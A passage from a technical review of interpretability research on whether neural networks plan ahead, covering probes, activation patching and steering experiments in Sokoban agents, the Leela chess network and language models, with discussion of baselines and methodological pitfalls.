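This largely answers the objection that extra ticks might only improve the network's representation of the current board. A better representation could make some arrows more accurate, but it would not by itself lengthen a path square by square until the plan no longer includes the fatal push.

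### The third move in Leela

Jenner and colleagues took the labels for their Leela probe from the puzzles' principal variations. They counted each side's move separately, so the first move is Leela's, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is Leela's next move. The probe has to predict the third move from the activations Leela produces before playing the first.

It does this in two stages. Let h(y) be the activations at square y after some layer, and let t₁ and t₃ be the squares on which the first and third moves end. The probe gives each of the 64 squares a score,

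score(y) = (U h(y)) · (V h(t₁)) + c,

and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(t₃ = y) = exp(score(y)) / Σ exp(score(z)), summed over all squares z.

U and V are learned matrices that each reduce the 768 activations at a square to 32 numbers, and c is a learned constant. The score is high when the activations at square y match those at the first move's destination in the way the probe has learned. Leela's output gives t₁. A second probe of the same form, with separate weights, then uses t₃ to predict the third move's starting square. The probes are called bilinear because the score is linear in the activations of each of the two squares. Jenner and colleagues copied the form from an attention head that appeared to carry information between these squares.

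The probe's accuracy for the destination square mostly rose through the network and peaked at 92% after layer 12. The same probe on a randomly initialised copy of Leela reached 15%. Random guessing among 64 squares would give less than 2%, so the probe can learn something about likely moves by itself, but far too little to explain the 92%.

The random network is a fairly easy baseline to beat, because a trained chess network also computes many facts about the present position, such as which squares each piece attacks. A probe with about 49,000 weights per stage might combine these facts into a good guess. The smaller version of Leela would make a stricter baseline. It presumably represents the present position quite well, but it can't solve any of the puzzles in the set, because Jenner and colleagues removed those it could. A much lower score on its activations would therefore suggest that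 the third move is decodable because Leela has computed it.

Only 22,500 of 900,000 puzzles passed both the filter and the requirement that Leela solve them. In 83% of those, compared with 47% before filtering, the first two moves end on the same square, usually because Leela sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. The 92% result therefore applies to difficult tactical positions with one best line, and the third move may be harder to decode in quieter positions.

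Cruz extended the probes to the fifth and seventh moves. The longest lines came from 2,200 puzzles with seven-move solutions. Accuracy fell for more distant moves, and for the seventh it was only slightly better than on a random network. Cruz concludes that Leela can process information up to seven moves ahead, but the decoding evidence for the seventh move is marginal.

In five-move puzzles where every move ends on a different square, the probes decoded both Leela's and the opponent's moves with high accuracy, although the opponent's fourth move was harder to decode than Leela's fifth. Accuracy was generally best at layer 13 and dropped sharply at the last layer, probably because the output needs only the next move. With the random network, accuracy was notably higher for the first two moves than for later ones, so the nearest moves can be partly guessed from the position.

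### Preparation or incidental usefulness

Work on language models began by decoding individual future tokens. In 2023, Pal, Sun and colleagues reported in *Future Lens* that the activations at one position contain information about several of the tokens that follow. Jenner and colleagues note that the study did not focus on whether this information influences the model's next token.

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) proposes two explanations for why a model's activations contain information about future tokens. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something at an early position because it will be useful at a later one, even though it does not help with the next token. In *breadcrumbs*, the model computes only what it needs for the next token, and the result is also useful later. For example, a model writing about a dog needs the subject to choose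 its next word, and the same subject makes "barked" more likely ten words later.

Activations can contain information about later tokens because the model computed it for later use (pre-caching) or because what it computed for the current token is also useful later (breadcrumbs). Only pre-caching is preparation, and probing cannot distinguish the two. Wu, Morris and Levine therefore used myopic training. In ordinary training, an error on a late token also adjusts the computation at earlier positions, which trains the model to prepare. Myopic training blocks that adjustment. If a myopically trained model predicts text as well as an ordinary one, the ordinary model probably gains little from preparation.

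The distinction matters for later studies because they decode much larger features of a text, such as its subject, which is useful both now and later.

### Predicting properties of a whole response

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, tried to predict properties of an entire response from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They chose six:

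- the length of the response
- the number of reasoning steps in a solution to a maths problem
- the animal that the model would choose for a story
- the option that it would select after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a difficult question would be correct
- whether its verdict on a factual claim would match the truth.

The experiments used four instruction-tuned models with seven or eight billion parameters, along with their base versions. The models always chose the most probable next token, so each prompt led to one response. The probes were small neural networks with one hidden layer. Because the classes were equally common, random guessing would score about 25% on the four animals, 20% on the five answer options and 50% on the two yes-or-no properties.

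The probes beat guessing on every classification task. Their predictions of response length and number of steps correlated strongly with the true values in the tuned models and more weakly in the base models. Probes trained on one dataset also worked, less accurately, on another dataset for the same task, such as a different collection of maths problems. Within a model family, the probes scored better on larger models, in tests of models with up to 72 billion parameters. When prompted to estimate the length of their own responses, most models did little better than chance, so the activations contained information missing from those estimates.

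Dong and colleagues conclude that the models plan part of their response as soon as they have read the prompt. Hanna and Ameisen disagree, arguing that the results are evidence of a goal at most, not of reasoning about how to reach it. A simpler explanation is that information in the prompt could be enough to make the predictions better than random guessing. A request for a detailed essay predicts a long response, a complicated maths problem predicts many steps, and an obscure question predicts a wrong answer. Success on a second dataset doesn't rule this out, because complicated problems need more steps in both datasets.

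The animal in a story is the most interesting case, since a prompt may leave that choice open. Dong and colleagues used probes to predict the animal at successive points in the text, up to the word before it appeared. Accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and recovered towards the end. They interpret this as a global plan, then a period of local writing, then a clearer plan. But the dip in accuracy is poor evidence that the plan had weakened, because the probes were trained on the end of the prompt and the same information may take a different form at later positions. The information may also stay at the prompt, where later positions can retrieve it by attention.

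### Recovering the next paragraph

In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the content of an upcoming paragraph rather than a single property. They recorded the activations of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, at the blank line between two paragraphs it had written, and decoded them in two ways.

One method, which requires no training, copies the activations onto the blank line of an otherwise empty prompt and has the same model generate text from there. The other trains a linear map from the activations to a list of 1,024 numbers that summarises the next paragraph. The list is in the format used by SONAR, a separate system that converts text into such summaries and back, so SONAR's decoder can write out the predicted paragraph.

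They used baselines that are more informative than random guessing. In one, they gave the model an empty prompt followed by the first one, five or ten tokens of the real paragraph, which shows how many of its tokens provide as much information as the activations. In another, the model rewrote the paragraph from the full preceding text, which shows the best score to reasonably expect. They measured similarity of meaning with a text-embedding model, on a scale where 1 is identical, and used a language model to grade the subject and the details.

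| Measure | Copied activations | Linear map | Opening tokens revealed | Full preceding text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of meaning | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.50 (five tokens) | 0.82 |
| Related subject or closer | 43% | 76% | 51% (ten tokens) | 99% |
| Shared details with supporting facts | 15% | 3% | 17% (five tokens) | 79% |

An empty prompt scored 0.20 for similarity and 4% for subject. Measured by similarity, the activations were about as informative as five tokens of the coming paragraph. The linear map recovered the subject better than ten real tokens did, but almost no specific facts. Results for whole documents were weaker. A similar map, applied to the activations at the end of the prompt, predicted an outline with at least a moderately close subject in 54% of cases and at least minimal shared detail in only 24%.

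Information about the next paragraph also appeared late. Pochinkov and colleagues applied the copying method to the tokens around the blank line between two paragraphs in 20 texts written by Gemma 2 9B, each of which changed topic at that point. The similarity of the decoded text to the second topic was 0.12 before the blank line, 0.48 at it and 0.65 after it. They conclude that the model is fairly short-sighted. In the Sokoban network, by contrast, the plan for the last box can often be decoded near the start of the game.

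Even the decoded subject may not be the model's own choice. The writing prompts in the main experiment listed topics to cover, so the activations at a blank line might just contain the next item on the list. A fair comparison would train the same linear map on SONAR summaries of the prompt and the earlier paragraphs. Only the activations' improvement over that baseline would be evidence that the model had worked something out in advance.

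### How far ahead the information reaches in text

Before turning to rhymes, Ma and Rui tested how far ahead they could predict tokens in ordinary prose from the models' activations. They had models continue 1,200 passages from the Pile, a large collection of mixed text, and trained linear probes to predict the token a given distance ahead. Accuracy fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens ahead, probes at every layer of the three models shown did no better than guessing from token frequency.

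In rhyming couplets, the rhyme word also comes about eight tokens after the line break, but probes at the line break predicted it far better. Distance alone therefore does not determine what probes can decode. The first line of a couplet also limits the final word to those that rhyme, whereas ordinary text seldom restricts the eighth token ahead so tightly.

Ma and Rui partly controlled for this by comparing positions within the same couplet. If the line break has a special role, a probe there should be more accurate than one at the first token of the second line. In the Gemma 3 family, the difference in accuracy grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, it was indistinguishable from zero up to 8 billion parameters and became clear only in the largest models. Results from small models may understate what the probes would find in larger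 ones.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) is closer to the Sokoban experiments, because its task has a fixed set of moves. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, had to navigate to a goal, and probes predicted its upcoming actions from its activations. The best probe predicted the next action 66.5% of the time, using activations recorded after the model had reasoned in writing. The best score for predicting five actions in a row was 7.3%, using activations recorded before the written reasoning. A probe with more layers did worse than the best one, so the results don't seem to come from a powerful probe solving the task itself.

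The baseline was 0.25ᴺ, the chance of guessing N actions at random from four possible moves. For five actions this is about 0.1%, far below the observed 7.3%. This baseline is too low because routes are not random, and an agent walking towards a goal often keeps going in the same direction. Suppose it repeats its previous move 70% of the time and starts in each direction equally often. Always guessing five moves to the right would then succeed in 0.25 × 0.7⁴, or 6%, of cases. A better baseline would predict the actions from the map and the positions of the agent and the goal. Timed lists of actions might also be the wrong labels to decode, since they were nearly undecodable even in the Sokoban agent, which did have a plan.

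Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, avoided probes because a probe's score depends on its size and training as well as on the network. They measured mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values a and b. It is zero if A and B are independent. Raw activations have too many dimensions for this calculation, so a separate network first compressed them into a limited set of codes. A was the code for the activations over the whole prompt, except those of the last layer. B was the code for the last layer's activations at a later token. The researchers divided each result by the largest in the same experiment, so the figures show how information falls with distance but not how much there is.

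The experiments used small language models trained on two artificial tasks. In one, the model continued sentences from an invented grammar, and the information in its activations about future tokens fell to about a fifth of its initial value by ten tokens ahead. In the other, the prompt listed the connections of a network of points in random order, and the model had to write a path of four or six points from a fixed start to a fixed goal. The information about later points stayed high in this task. With four-point paths, the prompt activations contained more information about the second intermediate point than about the first, as if the model worked backwards from the goal. Training the models to predict several tokens at once made no consistent difference.

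This method doesn't use a probe, but the prompt can still affect the result. In the path task, the list of connections determines which paths are correct, while the beginning of a sentence leaves its later words fairly open. The longer horizon in the path task might therefore reflect how tightly the prompt constrains the answer rather than how much the model computes in advance. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues do not treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning. Repeating the calculation on an untrained network, as Jenner and colleagues did with their probe, would show how much of the information comes straight from the prompt. Both tasks are also artificial, so how far ahead events can be decoded in open-ended stories remains an open question, as *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) points out.

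### Why a successful probe means less in text

A Sokoban board determines its own solutions, just as a prompt shapes its continuation. The Sokoban result is still convincing because finding a solution is hard and a linear probe cannot do it. The nine-square probe scored 0.52 on box pushes when given the raw board and 0.95 when given the network's state, and the difference reflects computation the network had already done. In text, much of the future is easy to predict from the input, so the raw-input baseline may be high, and a score reported without it is hard to interpret.

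Labels are also less clearly defined for text. A Sokoban board supplies 64 labelled squares at every step, which gave Bush and colleagues more than six million training examples for a probe with 160 weights. Text has no such grid, so the researcher has to decide whether to look for a rhyme, a topic, a length or an exact word, and at which position. Ma and Rui trained their couplet probes on 1,000 examples, with a separate weight for every combination of activation and vocabulary entry. Their tests on unseen couplets show that the probes did not merely memorise the training examples, but anyone who tries many labels, layers and positions will still find some high scores by luck.

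Researchers can fix the labels and positions before seeing the results, then confirm the best probe on fresh data. They can train the same probe on labels shuffled between examples, since any success on shuffled labels must come from the probe or the data. They can also vary the probe's size and compare positions within the same text. Even with these checks, a negative result is inconclusive, because the information may be present in a form that nobody thought to label.

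Researchers can measure how much the prompt alone predicts by training a baseline probe on the prompt's words, or on an unrelated model's summary of the prompt, and counting only the activation probe's improvement over that baseline. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) includes a check of this kind for a simple grammatical fact, whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Probes on the activations of Pythia 6.9B, an open model, could decode it, while probes on the prompt tokens and on random numbers stayed near chance. Closely matched prompts would be a harder test, because a probe that only picks up the topic will fail to separate two prompts that share nearly all their words but lead to different continuations.

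Sampling also limits how accurately a probe can predict future words. A language model's activations at the end of a prompt are the same every time it reads that prompt, but the text it then writes can vary. If it ends a couplet with "rabbit" half the time and "habit" the other half, no probe at the end of the prompt can predict the ending correctly more than half the time, so a mediocre score may be the best possible. Always taking the most probable token, as Dong and colleagues did, removes the variation, but people often use models with sampling. A more general solution is to generate many continuations of each prompt and compare the probe's probabilities with the observed frequencies. Once the model has started writing, the sampled words also reveal part of what follows, and the revealed-token baseline of Pochinkov and colleagues measures how much.

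### Decodable information may go unused

Even perfect baselines cannot show that a network uses the information a probe finds. In chess, the opponent's moves are easy to decode from Leela's activations, but Cruz found that disturbing the activations at the squares where those moves end has little direct effect on the move Leela chooses.

*Learning to Read Out* describes one way a probe can find a fact that a model's output does not yet reflect. The probe and the output layer may depend on different directions in the same activations. The paper combined models' activations from early in training with output layers from later in the same run. Replacing Pythia 1B's output layer at step 256 with the one from step 1,000 reduced the error in predicting the next token by 1.50 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). The activations at step 256 therefore already contained useful information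 that the model's own output layer could not yet use.

Rhyming provides the clearest evidence that a future word can be decoded from activations that have little effect on the model's choice of that word. Ma and Rui could decode the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest model of each of the three families, but replacing the activations there substantially changed the rhyme only in Gemma 3 27B.

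## Interventions on internal plans in Sokoban and chess networks

To test whether a network uses a plan that a probe can decode, researchers change the activations that seem to hold the plan and check whether the network's moves change to match. In Sokoban, they have written new plans into the agent's state. In chess, they have mostly replaced or removed information. This can show that Leela depends on something stored at the square of a future move, but it reveals less about what is stored there.

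### Sending the Sokoban agent the long way round

Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short and a long route to the same result. In the walking levels, all the boxes and targets lie in one part of the board, and the agent can get there by either route. In the box levels, three boxes start next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to its target by either route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. The researchers drew 25 levels of each kind, then reflected and rotated them to make eight versions of each, for a total of 200 levels of each kind.

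The edits use the weights of the one-square probes. To make the state at a square look more like answer k (a direction or "never"), the researchers added the probe's vector for that answer:

g′(x, y) = g(x, y) + w(k),

where g(x, y) is the list of 32 numbers for that square in one layer and w(k) is the probe's vector. The experiment had three parts:

1. At every step of the game, add the "never" vector to the squares of the short route.
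2. Add a direction vector to one square. In the walking levels this is the first square of the long route, and in the box levels it is the fourth box's starting square. Stop once the agent has stepped onto that square or pushed the box off it.
3. Let the agent play on, and count a success only if it solves the level by the long route.

As a control, the researchers repeated the edits with random vectors of similar length. The table shows the success rates, averaged over five trained probes and five random ones.

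| Layer edited | Walking levels | Random vectors | Box levels | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The direction vector marks only the first step of the long route, so the agent has to work out the rest. In the illustrated examples, the path that the probe decoded four steps into the game followed the long route and included unedited squares. The edit had therefore changed the agent's plan and not just its next move.

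Random vectors did surprisingly well in the walking levels, probably because these levels have only two routes, so anything that disrupts the short one may send the agent along the other. The random vectors' results also varied widely, with a standard deviation across the five random probes of 37.9 points in the third layer, larger than the average. The third-layer comparison is cleaner in the box levels, where the trained vectors succeeded 80.6% of the time and the random ones 4.1%.

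When Bush and colleagues left out the "never" vectors and added only the arrow, the success rate fell in both kinds of level, but much more in the walking levels. They suggest that the agent finds its own path largely by avoiding squares marked "never", whereas it builds box routes by extending arrows. When they varied the strength of the vectors, weak ones had little effect and very strong ones made the edits less successful, probably by pushing the activations outside their normal range. Adding arrows to two or three squares of the long route raised the success rate when the vectors were weak and lowered it when they were strong.

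### An edit in place of thinking time

Many kinds of interference can make an agent play worse, as it does when it takes the long route, so Bush and colleagues also tried to make it play better. They built 200 levels like the corridor levels described earlier, in which pushing the near box onto its target blocks the way to the far box. The agent solved none of these levels without thinking steps and the vast majority with them.

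The researchers added an arrow to the agent's state instead of giving the agent extra thinking steps. One version showed the agent stepping into the mouth of the corridor, and another showed the near box moving out of the way. They repeated the edit at every tick until the agent moved the near box. With these edits, the agent solved levels it had always failed when it had no extra thinking steps.

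This result helps explain what thinking steps do. Adding the first arrow puts the last step of the path directly into the agent's state. Without the arrow, the path grows backward along the corridor while the agent waits. If adding the arrow has much the same effect as waiting, the agent probably needed the time to grow this path.

The walking arrow was highly successful in the second layer, where the box arrow did no better than random vectors. In the third layer, the box arrow worked much better than the walking arrow. Bush and colleagues infer that the network checks for conflicts between the two kinds of plan in the second layer or between the second and third, and that it revises box routes in the third. This inference is tentative because the third layer's output feeds into the first layer at the next tick, so an edit in any layer can eventually affect the others.

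### Editing one square on hard levels

An edit can succeed more easily on levels with a ready-made second route. Taufeeque and colleagues tested their own agent on the hard Boxoban levels, which were not designed to have a second route. They also edited less of the board. They chose a new direction for a box or the agent and changed the state only at the square where that box or agent stood. The edit raised the probe's score for the new direction to a fixed level and set its scores for the other four answers to zero. They counted the edit as a success if the agent's action changed to match.

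| Edit | Average success | Best case |
|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent direction | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box to push next | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target to fill next | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The edits in the last two rows act as a rough control. They raised their probes' scores at least as high as the box-direction edit did (40 and 30, against 30), but rarely had the intended effect. Strong interference alone therefore does not explain the 49.3% for box directions.

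For the best-case column, Taufeeque and colleagues tried all three alternative directions in each case and counted a success if any of them worked without causing an obvious dead end, such as a box pushed against a wall when it would later have to move away from that wall. They did this because the agent seemed to ignore edits that would have led to such dead ends.

At least one of three attempts will succeed more often than a single attempt, whatever causes the failures. If each box edit had an independent 49.3% chance of working, at least one of three would work in 87% of cases (1 − 0.507³), slightly more than the 82.5% observed. The same calculation for agent directions gives 20%, almost exactly the observed rate. The best-case scores are compatible with the dead-end explanation but don't support it. The average is the better measure of how reliably an edit works.

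### Why the two Sokoban experiments seem to disagree

Edits to the agent's own path succeeded 98.8% of the time in one experiment and 7.1% in the other. They worked better than box edits in the first experiment and far worse in the second. The two designs have little in common beyond the use of probe vectors.

| | Bush and colleagues | Taufeeque and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Handcrafted, with two workable routes | Hard standard levels |
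| Squares edited | The short route and one square of the long route | The current square of the box or agent |
| Form of the edit | Adds the probe's vector | Sets the probe's scores to chosen values |
| Repetition | At every step, with the arrow removed once used | Measured separately at each step |
| Success | The agent solves the level by the long route | The agent's action matches the edit |

The levels probably matter most. In the walking levels, both routes lead to the same boxes, so the agent can change its path without changing where the boxes will go. On a hard level, the agent's next step usually depends on the box it is going to push. Editing only that step contradicts the box plan, which remains in the rest of the state. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest this explanation.

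One of their toy levels, with a single box next to a target and two equally good paths for the agent, supports this. When they edited the agent's directions along one of the paths on the first step, the agent followed whichever path they chose. So the kind of edit that usually failed on hard levels worked where it did not conflict with a plan for the boxes. This is only one level, but it makes it less likely that the results differ only because the groups trained different agents.

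The number of squares edited also matters, because an edit to one square leaves every alternative path in place. Bush and colleagues marked the whole short route "never", which removed the alternative to the path they wanted. Without those marks, their success in the walking levels dropped sharply.

Repeating an edit at each step stops the agent from going back to its old plan. In a nearly empty level, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the box directions for four steps, and the agent followed the edited directions. When the edits stopped at the fifth step, the agent computed a shorter route and abandoned the imposed one. They report that the agent usually drops poor plans imposed on it in this way. An agent that recomputes its plan at every tick will soon undo a single edit, even if it acts on its plan.

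The scoring also affects the comparison. A single action is easier to change than the course of a whole level, but Taufeeque and colleagues often tried to make the agent take bad actions. If the agent did not push a box into a dead end when steered to do so, the average score counted this as a failed edit, although a good planner would also avoid that push. In the two-route levels, by contrast, the target plan always solved the level.

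Finally, agent directions were harder for the probes to decode than box directions on the hard levels, so the vectors for agent directions may be less accurate. The form of the edit also seems to matter, since Taufeeque and colleagues say they needed their more precise method to see effects on the hard levels.

The experiments provide good evidence that both agents act on their box plans. An experimenter could redirect these plans in handcrafted levels, and about half the time in hard ones. The agent's planned path appears to be secondary, guiding the agent only where the box plan leaves the route open.

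### Chess positions that differ by one piece

Jenner and colleagues used activation patching on Leela rather than writing new moves into it. This method required pairs of positions that differed in little except the outcome of looking ahead. They found these pairs with the help of a weaker network, which was convolutional and had 390,000 parameters, compared with Leela's 109 million.

The weaker network first helped select the puzzles. A puzzle stayed in the set only if Leela gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of at least 50%, while the weaker network gave each of them at most 10% and gave the opponent's reply at least 50%. The last condition selects lines in which the reply is fairly obvious, because otherwise the third move could depend on which reply the opponent chose.

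The researchers then made a corrupted version of each position. A program generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving one other piece to an empty square. It discarded illegal positions and kept a candidate only if it met three conditions:

- Leela's probability for the original best move fell below 10%.
- The weaker network's log odds for that move fell by no more than 0.2.
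- Leela's value output did not rate the new position as much better for the player.

From the remaining candidates, the program chose the one that changed the weaker network's move probabilities least. If a new pawn attacked the square where the best move lands, for example, the weaker network's output would usually change too, and the program would reject that candidate. The changes it kept ruin the best move for a less obvious reason.

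Leela normally receives the current position and the seven before it. Inventing a plausible history for a corrupted board would be hard, so the researchers fine-tuned the network to ignore the history. The fine-tuned network played as well as the original.

### Patching the square of the third move

In one of the puzzles, White's only winning move is a knight sacrifice on g6. Black has to take the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The corrupted position differs from the original at h6. Jenner and colleagues ran Leela on the original position and replaced the activations at one square after one layer with those from the corrupted position. They repeated this for every square and layer and recorded how far the log odds of the knight move fell.

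In the early layers, the only large effect came from h6, where the two boards differ. In the middle layers, h4 became important, although no piece moves there until White's second turn. In the late layers, g6 had the largest effect, as expected, because the output stage reads the knight move partly from that square.

The averages over all the puzzles followed the same sequence. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88, which would take a probability of 50% down to 13%. As a demanding comparison, the researchers took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the corrupted square and the landing squares of the first and third moves. These maxima averaged 0.55, which would take a probability of 50% down to 37%.

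Intervening on the landing square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect, even in puzzles where it differed from the first move's landing square. Jenner and colleagues are unsure why. The reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much computation, or disturbing the opponent's best reply may not matter because it doesn't make Leela's first move any worse.

The third-move square could matter for a reason other than look-ahead, perhaps because it is a weak point near the king in the present position. The weaker network is meant to exclude such explanations, but it can exclude only rules that a small network has learned. A large network could have a more elaborate rule about the present position that neither filter excludes. The case for look-ahead therefore also depends on how Leela uses the information at that square.

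### One entry in one attention head

The change from the third-move square in the middle layers to the first-move square in the late ones suggests that something carries information between the two squares. To find it, Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of Leela's 360 attention heads in turn. One head, L12H12 (head 12 of layer 12), had a much larger average effect than any other.

Each head's attention pattern has 64 by 64 entries, one for every pair of squares. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest entry in head L12H12 was the one that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. The researchers set this single entry to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 entries to zero together had a much smaller effect.

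Leela has about 1.5 million attention entries for each position, so it is remarkable that a single one can have such a large effect. The information also flows in the direction look-ahead requires, from the consequences of a later move to the place where the network selects an earlier one. But the effect was smaller than 1.5 in most puzzles, so Leela must often pass on the information in other ways or not need it.

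All the effects were weaker in puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares. In these puzzles, removing the other 4,095 entries of L12H12 did more damage than removing the single one, so the head may have a different function there. The clearest evidence comes from puzzles where the opponent immediately captures a sacrificed piece.

### Blocking the consequences of the third move

Some of Leela's attention heads have patterns that resemble the legal moves of one type of piece. Jenner and colleagues call these piece-movement heads, and identified 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks by looking at examples. If a rook is going to land on h4, the rook heads could help work out what it would attack from there.

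To test this, the researchers left open the connection between the third move's starting and landing squares but blocked other information from leaving the landing square through the heads for the piece that makes the move. Leela could then still represent the move but not its effects on other squares. They used only puzzles whose best line continues after the third move, so that there were further consequences to work out.

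The log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the same square in the heads for other pieces had little effect, as did blocking a random square in the heads for the right piece. The effect therefore depends on which piece will move to the square. If the square were simply important in the current position, blocking it in the other heads should matter too.

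These heads probably also analyse the pieces already on the board, and the experiment doesn't show how Leela combines the results. It does show that Leela's choice depends on information from the third-move square about a piece that has yet to arrive there, as we would expect if Leela were looking ahead.

### Puzzles that Leela solves and then gets wrong

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela gets right. Sandmann and colleagues checked whether, in puzzles that Leela gets wrong, it had found the right move at some earlier layer.

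They used a version of the logit lens, a technique that passes intermediate activations to a network's normal output stage. To read out Leela's choice of move after a given layer, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero but kept the rescaling that those layers apply. This gives a full set of move probabilities for each layer, so each layer's output can play as a separate version of Leela. In a tournament between these versions, ratings rose from 351 for the raw input to about 1,000 after layer 5, changed little until layer 10, and then climbed steeply to 2,268 for the full network.

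In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles*. They found 8,648 that met filters like those in the earlier study, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved. They also required Leela to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played, so the network could follow the winning line after it had begun.

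In one example, Black wins by giving up a rook to capture on g4. The probability of this move reached 88% after layer 10 and was still 61% after layer 13, the second-to-last. It fell to 12% in the final output, where Leela gave a higher probability to a safe rook move that leaves the position roughly equal.

Most forgotten puzzles follow this pattern. The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of them and ends in checkmate in 45.6%. In 68.3%, Leela chose a quiet move instead. In 63.4%, the correct move still ranked first after the last layer's attention step, so the network usually switched moves in its final step, which processes each square separately.

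### Look-ahead is intact in the forgotten puzzles

A correct move at an intermediate layer doesn't prove that the network found it by looking ahead. With so many layers, one may produce the right move by chance or through a simple rule that favours checks and captures. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the three main look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles.

The results resembled those for solved puzzles, but the effects were somewhat smaller. The third move's landing square was again unusually important in the middle and late layers. Removing the single entry in L12H12 lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

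Two further measurements are more informative because they are made on individual puzzles. In the first, Sandmann and colleagues counted look-ahead as present if patching the third-move square had a larger effect than 95% of patches to random squares. Of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles they could test, 85.9% met this criterion.

The second experiment tested whether the solution depended on look-ahead. It used the 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move ranked first at the second-to-last layer. Removing the entry in head L12H12 displaced the correct move from first place in 29.9% of them, while removing all the other entries of that head did so in only 9.8%. Also removing the corresponding entry in a head of the next layer raised the figure from 29.9% to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for removing the most active other entry in each of the two heads.

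These figures are lower limits because information can take other paths through the network. They show that look-ahead contributed to the discarded solution in a substantial share of the forgotten puzzles. In the rest, look-ahead may also have contributed, or a simpler rule may have found the move.

In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, Leela's value output was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move it chose. But for this comparison, the network was given a board on which the move had already been played. For the puzzle position itself, its estimated chance of winning averaged only 21.6%, against 75.6% after the correct move. So an intermediate layer can rank the winning move first without the value output reflecting that the position is won.

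### Steering Leela away from safe play

The moves that replace the winning ones suggest that the late layers favour safety. To measure this, Sandmann and colleagues used the hand-written scoring terms of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine. A term c gives a position s a number for some property, such as the safety of the player's king. The preference of layer ℓ for that property is the average change it would bring about by choosing moves according to its own probabilities:

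Δc(ℓ) = Σ π(m) [c(s, m) − c(s)],

where the sum runs over all legal moves m, π(m) is the probability that layer ℓ gives to the move, and c(s, m) is the score of the position after it. Across 10,000 positions from computer games, the late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. Their preference for creating threats and exposing the opponent's king declined.

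This trend is only a correlation, so the researchers also steered the network. For each property and layer, they used ordinary game positions, with no puzzles, to calculate the direction in the activations that most increases the network's final preference for that property. They averaged this direction over positions and squares, then added it to the activations or subtracted it from them at different strengths.

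The best setting reduced the weight on the opponent's threats at layer 13, just before most of the overrides. On 10,000 general puzzles, it raised the success rate from 88.6% to about 92.4%. Leela solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed, but failed 129 it had solved. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. Random vectors were much less effective.

This is good evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the failures, but the intervention is blunt. The added vector is half as long as the average activation. With steering, Leela also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so part of the effect is to make it more aggressive on puzzles that often reward aggression. Steering recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in the same set. This higher rate would be expected if steering also lets the network play solutions it has already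 found. However, forgotten puzzles may be easier, and some steering directions unrelated to safety also helped, although less.

### What the training target would have been

Leela might have learned to prefer the safe moves because the search that supplies its policy's training targets also chooses them in these positions. To check this, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search on every forgotten puzzle with the settings used in training.

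The search gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average, and the most visits in 99.4% of puzzles. Leela's own output gave that move an average probability of 16.9%. In 77.5% of puzzles, the final layer made the policy worse by the measure used in training, moving it further from the target than it was at the second-to-last layer.

Training could still have produced such a layer because the layer helps in other positions. In the tournament, the last layer added about 600 rating points. A preference for safety that improves move choice in most positions will lower the average training error even if it causes mistakes in some unusual ones, and these puzzles probably never occurred in the training games. The complete chess engine can also correct many of the mistakes, because with enough search it finds the winning move despite the network's low estimate.

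The forgotten puzzles limit what we can conclude from finding an internal plan. Every look-ahead signal from the solved puzzles also appeared in these, and the interventions changed the probability of the correct move as expected, yet Leela played a different move. A plan can influence a network's output without determining it, so predicting the output requires checking what happens between the plan and the output.

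### What each experiment relied on

In all four experiments, the researchers had to know where the network represents a given square. The experiments differ in how the researchers knew what result to expect and how they ruled out simpler explanations.

| Experiment | Source of the expected result | Check against simpler explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Two-route levels (Bush and colleagues) | The design of the level | Random vectors of similar length |
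| Hard levels (Taufeeque and colleagues) | The direction chosen for the edit | Edits with other probes |
| Patching and attention cuts in Leela (Jenner and colleagues) | A unique best line | A weaker network and one-piece changes to the board |
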